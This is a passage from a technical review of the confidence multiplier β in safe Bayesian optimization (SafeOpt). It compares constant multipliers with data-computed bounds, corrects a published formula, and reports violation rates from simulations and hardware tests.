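For their experiment, even a crude bound on γ would have been enough. Each trial adds at most ½ ln(1 + κ²/λ) to the information gain, where κ is the prior standard deviation. They set the standard deviation of the noise to twice κ, so κ²/λ is ¼ and each trial adds at most 0.11. After 30 trials, γ is at most 3.4. If the true noise constant equals the standard deviation they assumed, the noise part of the self-normalized formula with δ = 0.01 is 3.0 before the first trial and at most 4.0 at the end of the run. A user could have calculated both numbers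 by hand before the first flight. Because the noise part alone exceeds 2, β = 2 was too small for that formula at this δ, whatever the value of B.

The complaint about B is much better founded. Fiedler and colleagues, who argue against heuristic constants, agree that it is very difficult to derive a norm bound from reasonable prior knowledge. But a user who fixes β still makes an unstated assumption about the norm. A constant of 2, for example, requires a norm below 2.

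That assumption would have been bold in the quadrotor example. The performance measure there is 95 percent of the initial controller's cost minus the cost of the controller being evaluated. If tuning had halved the initial cost, the tuned controller's performance measure would have been 45 percent of that cost. The prior standard deviation κ was 5 percent of the initial cost, so this value equals 9κ. Because no function value can exceed the norm times κ, the norm would have been at least 9.

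Users can also build caution into the model instead of into β. Berkenkamp and colleagues advise choosing a large noise variance, a large prior variance and short lengthscales when the right values are uncertain. Theory partly supports this advice. For example, a larger λ reduces the factor R/√λ, so overstating the noise variance by a factor of four cuts the noise part of the required β by half, or slightly more because the determinant also falls. A modest constant with a cautious kernel may therefore be safer than a large constant with an optimistic kernel.

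But the user then has to guess several numbers, and learns only from the trials whether they were cautious enough. Berkenkamp and colleagues report that the model settings for their second controller turned out to be conservative for the real system, which they could not have known in advance. A kernel with the wrong lengthscale can also exclude the true function altogether, as Fiedler and colleagues point out for the squared exponential kernel. In that case neither the theorem's multiplier nor a constant has a guarantee, which weakens the case for both.

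### What the successful runs show

For many engineers, the most persuasive argument for a constant is probably that robots using one stayed safe in tests. None of the 30 quadrotor trials fell below the safety threshold, and the simulated rover explored over 80 percent of the area it could safely reach without attempting an unsafe move. Fiedler and colleagues accept that reported successes like these show that a constant is a useful heuristic, but more than a quarter of the runs in their own simulations with β = 2 violated the constraint.

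A few successful runs cannot rule out a substantial risk. Even if the 30 quadrotor trials had been independent, 30 successes would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure probability of up to 9.5 percent per trial. The trials were not independent, because each choice depended on the earlier results. The theorem also concerns the failure probability of a whole run rather than a single trial. An experimenter would need 299 complete runs in a row without a violation to show, at the same confidence, that this probability is below 1 percent.

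Both experiments also had protection that did not come from β. The quadrotor's threshold was close to the performance of the stable initial controller. A controller can fall below such a threshold and still fly, so having no crashes is weaker evidence than having no threshold violations. Berkenkamp and colleagues expected unstable controllers to perform far worse than the threshold.

For the rover, Turchetta and colleagues set the threshold at a slope of 25 degrees, although the vehicle can climb 30. Over a one-metre step, this leaves a height margin of 11 centimetres, about 1.5 times the standard deviation of the measurement noise. An error of that size in the lower bound would have violated the formal constraint without stopping the rover. The run therefore succeeded partly because of the choice of threshold, and a user who sets the threshold at the machine's actual limit cannot expect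 the same result from the same β.

### No tuning phase

Engineers tune many parameters by trial and error, but a hard safety constraint rules this out for the multiplier β on the real system, because only an unsafe trial could reveal that β is too small. A safe run gives the user little reason to keep the current value and no information about how far they could lower it.

Tuning in simulation avoids the danger, but it produces a multiplier suited to the simulator. Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned on the real quadrotor partly because they had no model of its proprietary on-board controller. Reusing a constant from another robot is no safer, since the same β can produce a different degree of caution under a different kernel.

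In the rover experiment, Turchetta and colleagues did not adjust β, but they state that they had to tune the kernel's parameters to achieve both safety and satisfactory exploration, because the terrain grid was coarse. They worked in a simulation with a complete elevation map, where a failed attempt does no harm. The safe result with β = 2 therefore applies to a model that already suited the terrain, whereas a rover on unknown ground would have to get these parameters right the first time.

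When a robot can crash without damage, its users can tune β by trial and error. However, Fiedler and colleagues do not consider SafeOpt the best choice for such robots and would use an algorithm that accepts a few crashes in order to explore more aggressively.

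## Computing the required value from the data, and the size of the gap

A user who has a norm bound B can compute a rigorous multiplier without knowing the information gain γ. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, start from Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem and stop one step before its end. The original proof first arrives at a multiplier that contains the determinant of the observed kernel matrix, and only then replaces the determinant with its worst case, γ. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe leave the determinant in place:

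βₜ = B + (R/√λ) · √( ln det(I + Kₜ/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ).

This is the multiplier derived earlier from the two sources of error. The version printed in the 2021 paper agrees with it at λ = 1 but is too small for λ below 1. The difference affects the paper's experiments, as a recalculation below shows.

Berkenkamp and colleagues had already suggested the same replacement in passing in 2016. In 2021, Fiedler and colleagues wrote that bandit researchers seemed to know such data-based bounds were possible, but they found no attempt to use one in control engineering. In 2024, Fiedler, Trimpe and different coauthors traced the formula to Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis, published in 2012. The thesis proves a bound for linear functions in a general Hilbert space and adds a remark that translates it into kernel matrices. Combining the two gives the formula above. A usable multiplier could therefore have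 been derived three years before the first SafeOpt paper adopted the one that comes to about 960 in the running example.

### Why a value known only afterwards is enough

The determinant depends on where the algorithm samples, so β₅₀ cannot be computed before the fiftieth trial. This does not compromise safety, because SafeOpt needs the intervals for its next decision only after the earlier measurements have arrived, when the kernel matrix is available. The self-normalized inequality already contains the determinant computed from the observed data, so using that determinant does not add to the failure probability.

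Fiedler and colleagues had a different application in mind, robust control. An engineer learns a model from data, builds an uncertainty set around it, and then designs a controller that works for every system in the set. Here too, the set is needed only after the model has been learned.

A user who computes β from the data gives up a forecast of how many trials SafeOpt will need to explore everything it can safely reach. A theorem about this number has to bound β in advance, which still requires γ or something like it.

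The computation takes little work, because each trial adds an amount to the logarithm of the determinant that depends only on λ and on σ at the chosen input. SafeOpt has already computed that σ, so a running total is enough. The formula also works with kernels for which no one has derived a growth rate of γ, such as one that an engineer has built to respect a known physical constraint, as long as the kernel stays fixed during the run.

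### A worked example

This example uses B = 2, R = 0.5, λ = 1, δ = 0.01 and k(x, x) = 1. Before the first trial, the determinant is 1, so its logarithm is 0 and β = 2 + 0.5·√9.21 ≈ 3.5.

Suppose the algorithm then measures a single input 50 times. Every entry of the kernel matrix K is 1, so det(I + K) is 51 and its logarithm is 3.9. That gives β = 2 + 0.5·√(3.9 + 9.2) = 3.8. If the algorithm instead measures 50 inputs that are unrelated under the kernel, K is the identity matrix, the determinant is 2⁵⁰, its logarithm is 34.7, and β is 5.3.

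Any set of 50 samples gives a value within this range. The log-determinant is the sum of ln(1 + s/λ) over the eigenvalues s of the kernel matrix, and with k(x, x) = 1 these eigenvalues add up to the number of samples. Because the logarithm flattens as s grows, the sum is smallest when one eigenvalue equals the total and the rest are zero, as with repeated measurements of one input, and largest when all eigenvalues are equal, as with unrelated inputs.

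| Where the samples lie | ln det after 50 samples | β after 50 | β after 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at one input | 3.9 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Spread evenly over five unrelated inputs | 12.0 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Random, on an interval ten lengthscales long | 14.8 | 4.45 | about 5.3 |
| All at unrelated inputs | 34.7 | 5.3 | 11.4 |

The third row uses the squared exponential kernel. Its value for 50 samples follows from the 2021 experiments, and the value for 500 is an estimate from the kernel's spectrum.

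Real runs resemble the third row more than the fourth. On a bounded domain, 500 inputs cannot all be far apart, and under a smooth kernel the function values at nearby inputs are highly correlated. On the interval in the table, about eight eigenvalues exceed 1 with 50 samples, and about ten do with 500. The extra 450 samples mostly enlarge eigenvalues that were already large, and each of these adds only logarithmically to the total. With a rough kernel, short lengthscales or many input dimensions, more eigenvalues contribute substantially, and β moves toward its value in the last row.

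The example also shows that replacing γ with the determinant lowers the required value only slightly. The log-determinant is never more than 2γ, so for γ = 5 the new formula gives at most 4.2, compared with 4.3 from Chowdhury and Gopalan's. Even if the data carried no information, the required value would still be 3.5. The main gain is that the user can compute the value exactly, without searching over data sets that were never collected.

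### Coverage tests with known functions

Fiedler and colleagues tested how the intervals behave on functions they had constructed with known norms. They believed this was the first such test, since earlier authors had tested only complete algorithms or used functions that did not come from a known RKHS.

The experiment used 50 random functions of norm 2 on the interval from −1 to 1, with 10,000 data sets for each function. Each data set had 50 inputs chosen uniformly at random and normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. A GP was fitted to each data set, and the run counted as a failure if the function left the interval μ ± βσ at any point on a grid of 1,000 points. The experiment covered a squared exponential kernel and a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2, both with lengthscale 0.2. The bounds B = 2 and R = 0.5 were exact.

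| δ | Squared exponential, published β | Matérn, published β | Squared exponential, recalculated β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.20 | 4.33 | about 5.5 |
| 0.01 | 4.45 | 4.57 | about 5.8 |
| 0.001 | 4.67 | 4.78 | about 6.1 |
| 0.0001 | 4.88 | 4.98 | about 6.4 |

The published values of β hardly varied between data sets, with standard deviations of at most 0.02. Making the allowed failure probability δ a thousand times smaller raises β only slightly, by less than 0.7.

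No run failed for either kernel at any δ. At δ = 0.1 the theorem would have allowed about 1,000 failures per function, so the intervals were clearly wider than these tests required. Some of this slack is expected, because the theorem holds over every round, even when an algorithm chooses inputs in response to earlier noise, while the tests covered a single round with inputs drawn independently of the noise.

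Fiedler and colleagues then tested how far the multiplier could be reduced below the formula's value. They kept δ = 0.01 and tried 20 multipliers, evenly spaced from 2 up to that value. For the Matérn functions, even β = 2 produced no failures. For the squared exponential functions, which had the same lengthscale and norm bound, multipliers close to 2 failed much more often than 1 percent of the time. A user in these tests could not have told from the constant alone whether it was large enough.

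### The factor that went missing

The fourth column of the table is there because the published values do not match the setting in which Fiedler and colleagues used them. The 2021 paper prints the formula as

β = B + R √( ln det(K + λ̄I) + 2 ln(1/δ) ), where λ̄ is the larger of 1 and λ.

At λ = 1 this is identical to the formula at the start of this section. For smaller λ, including the 0.5 used in the experiments, it lacks the factor 1/√λ and computes the determinant as if λ were 1.

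The proof mistakenly drops the factor 1/√λ, which appears in one line but not in the result. The proof also relies on the false claim that raising λ to 1 can only increase the amount of noise that the regression fits. A larger λ smooths more, so the regression fits less of the noise. For example, in a direction where the kernel matrix has eigenvalue 1, the regression fits two thirds of the noise at λ = 0.5 and half at λ = 1.

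Solving the four squared exponential values in the printed table for the log-determinant gives about 14.75 each time if the factor in front of the root is R = 0.5. This agreement confirms that the formula behind the table uses R rather than R/√λ, which would have been 0.71.

In *UncertaintyBounds21*, the code repository for the paper, Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021) link to a corrected version of the article and state that they updated the code to match. Fiedler and colleagues restated the formula in 2024 with both R/√λ and K/λ. For λ below 1, the restated formula agrees exactly with the bound from Abbasi-Yadkori's thesis.

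The published table is enough to bound the corrected values. At λ = 0.5, an eigenvalue s contributes ln(1 + 2s) instead of ln(1 + s), which is an increase but less than a doubling. The log-determinant therefore lies between 14.75 and 29.5, which puts β at δ = 0.01 between 5.5 and 6.4. Estimating the eigenvalues from the kernel's spectrum gives a β of about 5.8. The tests without failures still support the theorem, because the corrected intervals are wider than the ones that already contained every function.

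The correction has less effect than the increase in β suggests. The published values are the right multipliers for a regression with λ = 1, where σ is larger. For 50 measurements of one input, λ = 1 gives β = 3.8 and σ = 0.14, so the interval extends 0.53 to each side of the mean. With λ = 0.25, the true noise variance, β rises to 5.8 but σ falls to 0.071, so the interval extends 0.41 to each side. Fiedler and colleagues noted in 2021 that any λ is admissible and that the best choice is unclear.

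The later formulas have two smaller problems. The preprint of the 2024 paper gives the thesis version but omits the square root on the determinant. A user who copies it gets 6.4 instead of 5.3 for the 50 unrelated inputs, which is safe but more conservative than necessary. For λ above 1, the corrected 2021 formula gives a larger value than the thesis version. The difference grows with the number of samples, although Fiedler and colleagues call it negligible in practice. After 50 measurements of one input with λ = 2, the thesis version gives 3.2 and the corrected 2021 formula gives 4.4, so the thesis version is the better one to program.

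### Use in a controller

In the same 2021 paper, Fiedler and colleagues tried the formula in a predictive controller, which repeatedly plans several steps ahead and carries out only the first. The simulated system was a mass on a spring with a damper and an unknown friction-like force that depended on the speed. The controller had to bring the mass to rest while keeping its state and input within fixed limits. To allow for the unknown force, it planned with tighter limits than the real ones, and the more uncertain the estimate of the force, the tighter those limits had to be.

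Without data, the controller was given only the bound that the force lay between −7 and 7. Fiedler and colleagues then drew 100 noisy samples of the force, fitted a GP and passed the interval μ ± βσ with δ = 0.001 to the controller. This made the set of states in which it could plan much larger. They did not have to change the controller, and its existing guarantees, including that it stays within the limits and settles near the rest position, still held with a probability of at least 99.9 percent.

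That probability depends on the missing factor. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, so the formula as printed in 2021 gives a β of about 2.1, of which the norm bound contributes 2 and the noise term about 0.1. If the regression used the true noise variance, λ = 0.0001, then R/√λ is 1 and the corrected β is at least 7.4, wherever the samples lie. The practical result probably still holds, because σ at a sampled input would be below 0.01, and even a β of 20 would leave an interval of less than 0.2 on each side, compared with the original 7.

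Part of the improvement also came from the assumptions rather than the data. The kernel in this example has k(x, x) = 4, so a function of norm 2 cannot exceed 4 in absolute value. Anyone justified in assuming B = 2 could have narrowed the range from ±7 to ±4 without taking any samples.

### A wrong lengthscale

So far, the GP has used the kernel that generated the functions. Fiedler and colleagues also tested a squared exponential kernel with the wrong lengthscale.

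In one test, the functions came from a kernel with lengthscale 0.5 while the GP used 0.2, so the user expected rougher functions than the real ones. No run failed, and β was the same as before. Fiedler and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that the theorem holds unchanged because the RKHS of the shorter lengthscale contains every function in the RKHS of the longer one.

The function belongs to the larger space, but its norm there can be higher, so the conclusion goes slightly too far. A function that stays nearly flat over a long stretch is simple to represent with a long-lengthscale kernel, but with a short lengthscale it must be built from many separate bumps. For the norm never to rise, the short-lengthscale kernel minus the long-lengthscale one would have to be a valid kernel. Both equal 1 when the two inputs coincide, so their difference is zero there. A valid kernel that is zero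 whenever its inputs coincide is zero everywhere, so the two kernels would have to be identical.

For each input dimension, using a lengthscale shorter than the true one can raise the norm by a factor of up to the square root of the ratio of the two lengthscales. With several input dimensions, these factors multiply. In this test the factor is √2.5, or about 1.6, so a user who knows that the norm is at most 2 under the true kernel should enter B = 3.2. The slack in the intervals evidently made up for the difference. A user who chooses short lengthscales as a precaution should also raise B.

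The opposite mistake is the dangerous one. When the functions came from lengthscale 0.2 and the GP used 0.5, some functions left their intervals more often than δ allows:

| δ | Published β | Functions (of 50) that failed more often than δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.88 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 4.16 | 6 |
| 0.001 | 4.41 | 12 |
| 0.0001 | 4.64 | 13 |

The multipliers are lower here than with the correct kernel. A kernel that assumes smooth functions implies higher correlations between the function values at the 50 inputs, so the determinant is smaller and β falls when it should rise. The formula cannot account for the error in the kernel, because the determinant depends only on the inputs and the assumed kernel.

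A stricter δ also helped less than it should have. Reducing δ from 0.1 to 0.0001 cuts the allowed number of failures per function from 1,000 to 1 but increases β by only a fifth. These multipliers lack the factor 1/√λ, and correcting this would make them at least about a fifth larger. Repeating the experiment with the corrected multipliers would probably find fewer functions that exceed the allowed number of failures, although no value of β from this formula has a guarantee when the kernel is wrong.

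### The price of a robust interval

Fiedler and colleagues derived an interval that holds even if the true kernel differs from the assumed one, as long as the two never differ by more than a known amount ε. To widen the ordinary interval, they raise the noise variance in the formula for β from λ to λ + nε, where n is the number of samples. They also increase σ by a further term, and they add to the interval's width an offset proportional to the overall size of the measurements, so the width stays positive even where σ is zero.

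For lengthscales of 0.2 and 0.5, ε is about 0.59, and with 50 samples the variance inside β rises from 0.5 to about 30. Fiedler and colleagues repeated the failed test with this interval, and every function stayed inside it in every run. But its average width was between 95 and 97.5, which they describe as "some conservatism". A function of norm 2 under this kernel always stays between −2 and 2, so the norm bound alone gives a band of width 4 without any data. SafeOpt could never add an input to its safe set using lower bounds as low as those from Fiedler and colleagues' interval.

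Another proposed bound applies to experiments in which the user fixes all inputs in advance. It contains no determinant, but it limits the total noise in all n measurements. For 50 measurements of one input, it amounts to a multiplier of 6.7, compared with 3.8 from the determinant formula. The bound does not apply to SafeOpt, which chooses its inputs during the experiment.

### Test functions that hide failures

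The failures with the wrong lengthscale appeared only because Fiedler and colleagues generated their functions in an unusual way. The standard method picks between 5 and 200 random centres, places a copy of the kernel at each, adds the copies with random weights and rescales the sum to the desired norm. When they repeated the test with functions made this way, none failed too often.

The other method uses an orthonormal basis of the RKHS, a set of mutually orthogonal functions that each have norm 1. It combines between 5 and 50 of the first 50 basis functions with random weights. The resulting functions have the same norm under the same kernel as before, but they make sharper turns. In the tests with the correct kernel, small multipliers failed more often on these functions.

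The theorem has to hold for every function with norm at most B, but a simulation tests only the kinds of function its generator tends to produce, which almost never include the awkward ones. Fiedler and colleagues warned of their own result that a bound may look very conservative on one family of functions and be sharp for another. The warning applies even more to a constant. When someone reports that β = 2 never failed in 100 random functions, the first thing to check is how they made the functions, since sums of randomly placed kernel copies are the most common choice and, on this evidence, less likely to expose a multiplier that is too small.

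### How far the constants fall short

In 2024, Fiedler and colleagues judged that the formula's intervals in the 2021 experiments are rarely much larger than those from common heuristics. This is about right for functions of norm 2. At δ = 0.01, the formula gives a multiplier of 3.8 to 5.3 after 50 samples with λ = 1, and about 5.8 in the corrected 2021 setting. These worst-case values are about two to three times a constant of 2, and 1.3 to 1.9 times a constant of 3.

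The required value is close to the constant mainly because the norm is small. With B = 10 and everything else as in the worked example, the formula gives 11.8 to 13.3 after 50 samples, about six times the constant of 2. The functions that Fiedler and colleagues used in 2024 to test SafeOpt itself had norm 10 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. With λ equal to the noise variance, β is at least 14.3 after 100 samples, about seven times the constant. In all of these experiments, the researchers knew B because they had built the functions. On a real machine, B has to be guessed, and the error in that guess can easily be larger than the determinant's entire contribution to β.

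The gap also changes during a run, so a constant that is adequate at the start may become too small as the algorithm explores. In the worked example, a constant of 3 is below the formula's value of 3.5 even before the first trial. A constant of 4 is large enough at the start and remains so for at least nine trials, whichever inputs the algorithm chooses, and for almost 900 if it keeps measuring the same input. After 500 unrelated inputs, the formula's value is nearly three times as large.

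## Safety violations measured with constant multipliers

The formula for β gives a sufficient multiplier, so a smaller constant may still be safe for a particular function. Experiments are needed to measure how often a smaller constant fails. Fiedler and colleagues ran two in 2024, one on the intervals alone and one on SafeOpt.

### How often the intervals fail

For the first experiment, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions of norm 10 on the interval from 0 to 1, using a squared exponential kernel with a lengthscale of 0.14. They built the functions from an orthonormal basis, the method that had exposed the most failures in the 2021 tests. For each function, they generated 10,000 data sets of 100 random inputs, with normal noise of standard deviation 0.1. They gave the GP the correct kernel and noise variance, set β to 2, and counted a failure whenever the function left its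 confidence interval anywhere on a fine grid.

On average, 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets per function produced a failure, with a standard deviation of 3,882. A guarantee with δ = 0.01 would allow about 100 failures per function.

The standard deviation matters more here than the average. If every function had failed with the same probability of 27 percent, the standard deviation of the failure counts would have been only about 45. The largest standard deviation possible with this average is about 4,450, which would require about 27 functions to fail on every data set and the others on none. The measured value is not far from that maximum. The published average and standard deviation imply that at least 74 of the 100 functions failed on either fewer than a quarter or more than three quarters of their data sets.

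The two sources of error explain this pattern. For a function of norm 10, the error that does not come from noise can be as large as 10σ. Where this error is well above 2σ, the interval fails on nearly every data set, regardless of the noise, but where it is small, the interval can fail only through unlucky noise.

A user has one function, and an average failure rate of 27 percent is little help in predicting the failure rate on that function. The quantities in the theorem don't help either, because all 100 functions had the same norm, kernel and noise.

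The interval on which the functions were defined is uncertain. In the preprint, Fiedler and colleagues reported the same counts but described functions on the interval from −2 to 2, with data only between 0 and 1. In that setting, many failures could have occurred where there were no data. The journal version gives the interval from 0 to 1 throughout.

### From a failed interval to an unsafe trial

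Many failed intervals do not lead to safety violations. If the function lies above its interval, SafeOpt only underestimates its value at that input. If the function lies below its interval, the input can still be safe. For example, if the safety threshold is 0, an input with a lower bound of 3.2 and a true value of 3 is safe even though its interval has failed.

In the version of SafeOpt with a Lipschitz constant, which Fiedler and colleagues tested, even an error near the threshold can be harmless. Suppose the threshold is 0, f never changes by more than 10 per unit of distance, and the user cautiously sets L to 11. A safe input x has a true value of 0.5, and an unsafe input 0.06 away has a true value of −0.05. The unsafe input enters the safe set through x only if the lower bound at x is at least 11 · 0.06 = 0.66. With σ = 0.1 and β = 2, the posterior mean at x would have to be at least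 0.86, which is 3.6 standard deviations too high. If the mean were 2.5 standard deviations too high, the true value would still fall outside the confidence interval, but the lower bound would be 0.55, too low to admit the unsafe input.

An unsafe input in the safe set causes a violation only if the algorithm chooses it. This is quite likely, because SafeOpt picks the marked input with the widest confidence interval, and inputs just beyond the sampled region tend to have wide intervals. The original algorithm also never removes an input from the safe set, so the risk remains until the end of the run.

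The direct version lacks the Lipschitz allowance, so an unsafe input enters the safe set as soon as its own lower bound reaches the threshold.

### SafeOpt with a constant and with the computed multiplier

In the second experiment, Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt itself on functions of the same kind. They set the safety threshold 0.2 standard deviations below each function's mean, so that every function had sizeable safe and unsafe regions. They gave the algorithm a Lipschitz constant 10 percent above the function's steepest slope and started each run from a random safe point.

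They compared β = 2 with Real-β-SafeOpt, their name for the original algorithm with β computed in every round from the log-determinant formula. They claim no new theory for this variant, but they knew of no earlier test of it.

On one function, 2,862 of 10,000 runs with β = 2 evaluated an unsafe input. Real-β-SafeOpt, with δ = 0.01 and the norm bound set to the true norm of 10, evaluated no unsafe inputs in 10,000 runs on the same function. When Fiedler and colleagues set the bound to 2.5, below the true norm, 1,338 runs evaluated an unsafe input.

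They selected this function because it showed many violations, as they state in an appendix. The results for all 100 functions, again with 10,000 runs each, look less alarming:

| Multiplier | Runs with a violation | Same, worst function | Runs not started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Computed, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
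| Computed, B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Computed, B = 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |

Picking the worst of 100 functions is a fair way to test the guarantee, since the theorem has to hold for every function with norm at most B. Chance cannot explain that function's failure rate of 28.62 percent. A function with a true failure probability of 1 percent would produce about 100 violations in 10,000 runs, and the highest of 100 such counts would hardly ever exceed 140. The average of 3.95 percent is a better estimate of how often SafeOpt with β = 2 fails on functions of this kind, and it is still about four times the rate that δ = 0.01 allows.

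At B = 2.5, the mean violation rate over all functions was 0.859 percent, below the allowed 1 percent, but the rate on the worst function was 13 times the allowed one. This setting would have passed a benchmark that reported only the mean.

### Caution and performance

Real-β-SafeOpt had no safety violations, but with the correct norm, 30 percent of its runs count as "not started", which presumably means that the safe set never grew beyond its starting inputs. Such runs cannot violate the constraint, so they account for part of the clean record. The remaining runs, almost 700,000, explored without a violation. With a norm bound twice the true value, more than two thirds of the runs never started.

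The last column of the table measures the quality of the algorithm's final choice, on a scale where 0 is the safety threshold and 100 percent is the function's true maximum. β = 2 scores six points higher than the computed multiplier, but Fiedler and colleagues consider such a comparison meaningless because the two variants solve different problems. If the user found the constant by trial and error, those earlier trials are part of the method, and some of them may have been unsafe. If the user chose it by habit, the hard safety constraint is gone, leaving a cautious form of ordinary Bayesian optimization. They therefore tested the performance of Real-β-SafeOpt against their own Lipschitz-based algorithm, which keeps the hard constraint.

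Their objection rules out a ranking, but the numbers are still useful to someone who can tolerate a few violations. For these functions, the constant multiplier improved performance by about six points, but one run out of 25 had a violation. Even this comparison favors the constant, because the performance measure deducts nothing for a violation. A run can get the full score for its final choice even if its third trial would have wrecked the robot.

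### A wrong norm bound or a wrong lengthscale

A computed multiplier protects the user only if its inputs are right. If B is set to 2.5 when it should be 10, β is too small by 7.5 in every round, and the user gets no warning.

Raising the constant from 2 to 3 would probably not have made the function with B = 2.5 safe, whichever of two noise levels the run used. The table does not specify the noise, but Fiedler and colleagues' description of this function suggests a variance of 0.01. With λ equal to that variance, the formula gives a β of at least 5.5 from the first round on. Their later experiments combine the same λ with much weaker noise, for which the formula would give a β between 2.8 and 3.5 over 20 trials.

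In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) argue from these results that nobody can ensure the practical safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms as long as it depends on a norm bound, because engineers cannot derive one from what they usually know about a plant. Estimating the norm numerically does not solve the problem, because such methods generally give lower bounds and safety requires an upper bound. Deliberately choosing a huge B does not solve it either, as the runs with B = 20 show.

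The GP's other settings matter just as much. In another test, on functions from a Matérn kernel, Fiedler and colleagues gave Real-β-SafeOpt a lengthscale four times the true one. They report violations in 12.57 percent of all runs and, for the worst function, in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43 percent). Both rates are far above 1 percent, but at least one must be wrong, because the worst function cannot fail less often than the average.

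According to the review by Stenger and colleagues, the developers of a real autonomous race car that used β = 2 also reported safety violations, which they attributed to misspecified GP hyperparameters (settings such as the lengthscale and the kernel's amplitude). Many later users therefore fixed these settings before the run instead of re-estimating them from the data, though the review notes that it is not always clear how to choose them for a truly unknown function.

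The algorithm uses only the product βσ. A lengthscale that is too long makes σ too small, but a larger β might have prevented the resulting violation. An engineer therefore cannot tell from an unsafe trial alone whether β or σ was too small.

### The record on hardware

Safe Bayesian optimization has also worked in several applications. Stenger and colleagues list quadrotors, a rotational drive, a Furuta pendulum (an inverted pendulum on a rotating arm) and legged robots as systems that engineers have tuned with it. They cite four papers as examples of β = 2, including the race car study, and two as examples of β = 3, but give no violation counts. The only counts available for β = 2 are still those for the quadrotor and the simulated Mars rover, which had no violations.

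The fair baseline for these runs is optimization without any safety mechanism. Berkenkamp and colleagues turned to SafeOpt because automatic tuning often evaluated unstable controllers and caused failures early on. A constant multiplier of 2 is a real improvement over that, even without a guarantee.

It is less clear how much of the success is due to the constant. Stenger and colleagues found that most users combine it with a Matérn kernel (ν = 3/2) and short lengthscales. With such a kernel, σ rises quickly away from the data, so the algorithm takes small steps, which may explain part of the success. The 2021 coverage tests, in which β = 2 never failed for Matérn functions, fit this explanation. Users who keep the constant but choose a smoother kernel cannot rely on the same record.

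Violation counts from hardware and from simulation also measure slightly different things. In a simulation, the experimenter knows f and can check every trial against its true value. On a machine, the experimenter has only the noisy measurement. Assuming normal noise, an input whose true value is one noise standard deviation below the threshold will still look safe in 16 percent of trials. Fiedler and colleagues also warn that a safe input close to the threshold can trigger a false alarm and a needless emergency stop.

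### What a number of safe runs proves

If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of n safe runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is below 5 percent when p is greater than 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n because ln 20 ≈ 3. So after n runs without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

| Safe runs in a row | Upper limit on the failure rate per run |
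|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

Each complete run on the same machine counts as one trial, so the quadrotor experiment is a single success and rules out only failure rates above 95 percent. Real-β-SafeOpt completed 10,000 runs on the selected function without a safety violation, which limits its failure rate there to 0.03 percent, far below the 1 percent that the theorem allows.

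Pooling runs from different laboratories gives a larger n, but the limit then applies to the average over their machines. A few dozen safe demonstrations are also compatible with the failure rates in the simulations. If 30 laboratories each ran SafeOpt with β = 2 once, on plants that behaved like functions drawn at random from the 100 test functions, all 30 runs would be safe with a probability of about 30 percent. Even on the worst of the 100 functions, a single run would be safe 71 percent of the time, and nine runs would be needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure.

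Published runs are probably a favourable sample, too, because a team whose robot crashes has good reason to change the settings before publishing. Stenger and colleagues classify 26 of the 110 hardware studies in their review as laboratory demonstrators, which researchers mainly use to show that a new method works in principle.

### Synthetic functions and real plants

All the violation rates from 2024 were measured on synthetic functions of one variable. In some respects these functions are harder than a typical plant. The orthonormal basis produces bumpy curves, and the threshold falls in the middle of their range, so a large part of the domain is unsafe. An engineer who starts from a stable controller and sets a lenient threshold may never come near an unsafe region.

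In the quadrotor example, halving the initial cost would have implied a norm of at least 9, so a norm of 10 may be less extreme than it looks beside a constant of 2.

In other respects the simulations were easier than reality, and Fiedler and colleagues call their setting relatively benign. The GP had the right kernel, lengthscale and noise variance, and the Lipschitz constant was valid. Engineers can't count on any of this for a new machine. The experiments also used the version of SafeOpt with the Lipschitz allowance, while Berkenkamp and colleagues flew their quadrotor with the direct version. The failure rate of one version does not establish the failure rate of the other.

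The number of inputs is another difference. A function of one variable has only a few points on its safety boundary, while the boundary for a controller with three gains is a surface. At the same spacing, a grid of 100 points in one dimension becomes a grid of a million in three, so many more lower bounds have to hold at once. This suggests that a fixed β is riskier in higher dimensions, but the 2024 tests of β = 2 did not cover them. Measuring the effect would take thousands of runs on functions of several variables, using the direct version of the algorithm and the kernels that engineers use.

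## What guarantee a constant multiplier still carries

Fiedler and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a heuristic β "invalidates all theoretical safety guarantees", and in 2025 that these guarantees "are lost". Stenger and colleagues made the weaker claim that such heuristics "often" invalidate the guarantees. The guarantee that remains depends on whether f is a random draw or a fixed function, and on whether the guarantee covers a single query, a whole run, or every input in every round. SafeOpt's theorem is for the hardest case, a fixed function with a guarantee that covers every input in every round. In easier cases a constant has a provable guarantee, though sometimes a very weak one.

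### If the function is a draw from the GP

Suppose f is a random draw from the GP whose kernel the algorithm uses, and the noise is normal with variance λ. Given the measurements so far, f(x) is normal with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). The probability that f(x) falls below the lower bound μ − βσ is Φ(−β), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For β = 2 this is 2.3 percent, about half the error rate of the usual 95 percent interval, because only a value below the interval can cause a violation.

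The direct version of SafeOpt queries an input outside the seed set only if its current lower bound is at least h. Such an input can be unsafe only if its true value lies below that lower bound, which happens with probability at most Φ(−β). The expected number of violations over T queries is therefore at most T·Φ(−β). This holds even if the violations are dependent, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values.

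| | β = 2 | β = 3 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given input lies below its lower bound | 2.3% | 0.13% | 0.003% |
| Expected violations in 50 queries, at most | 1.14 | 0.07 | 0.002 |
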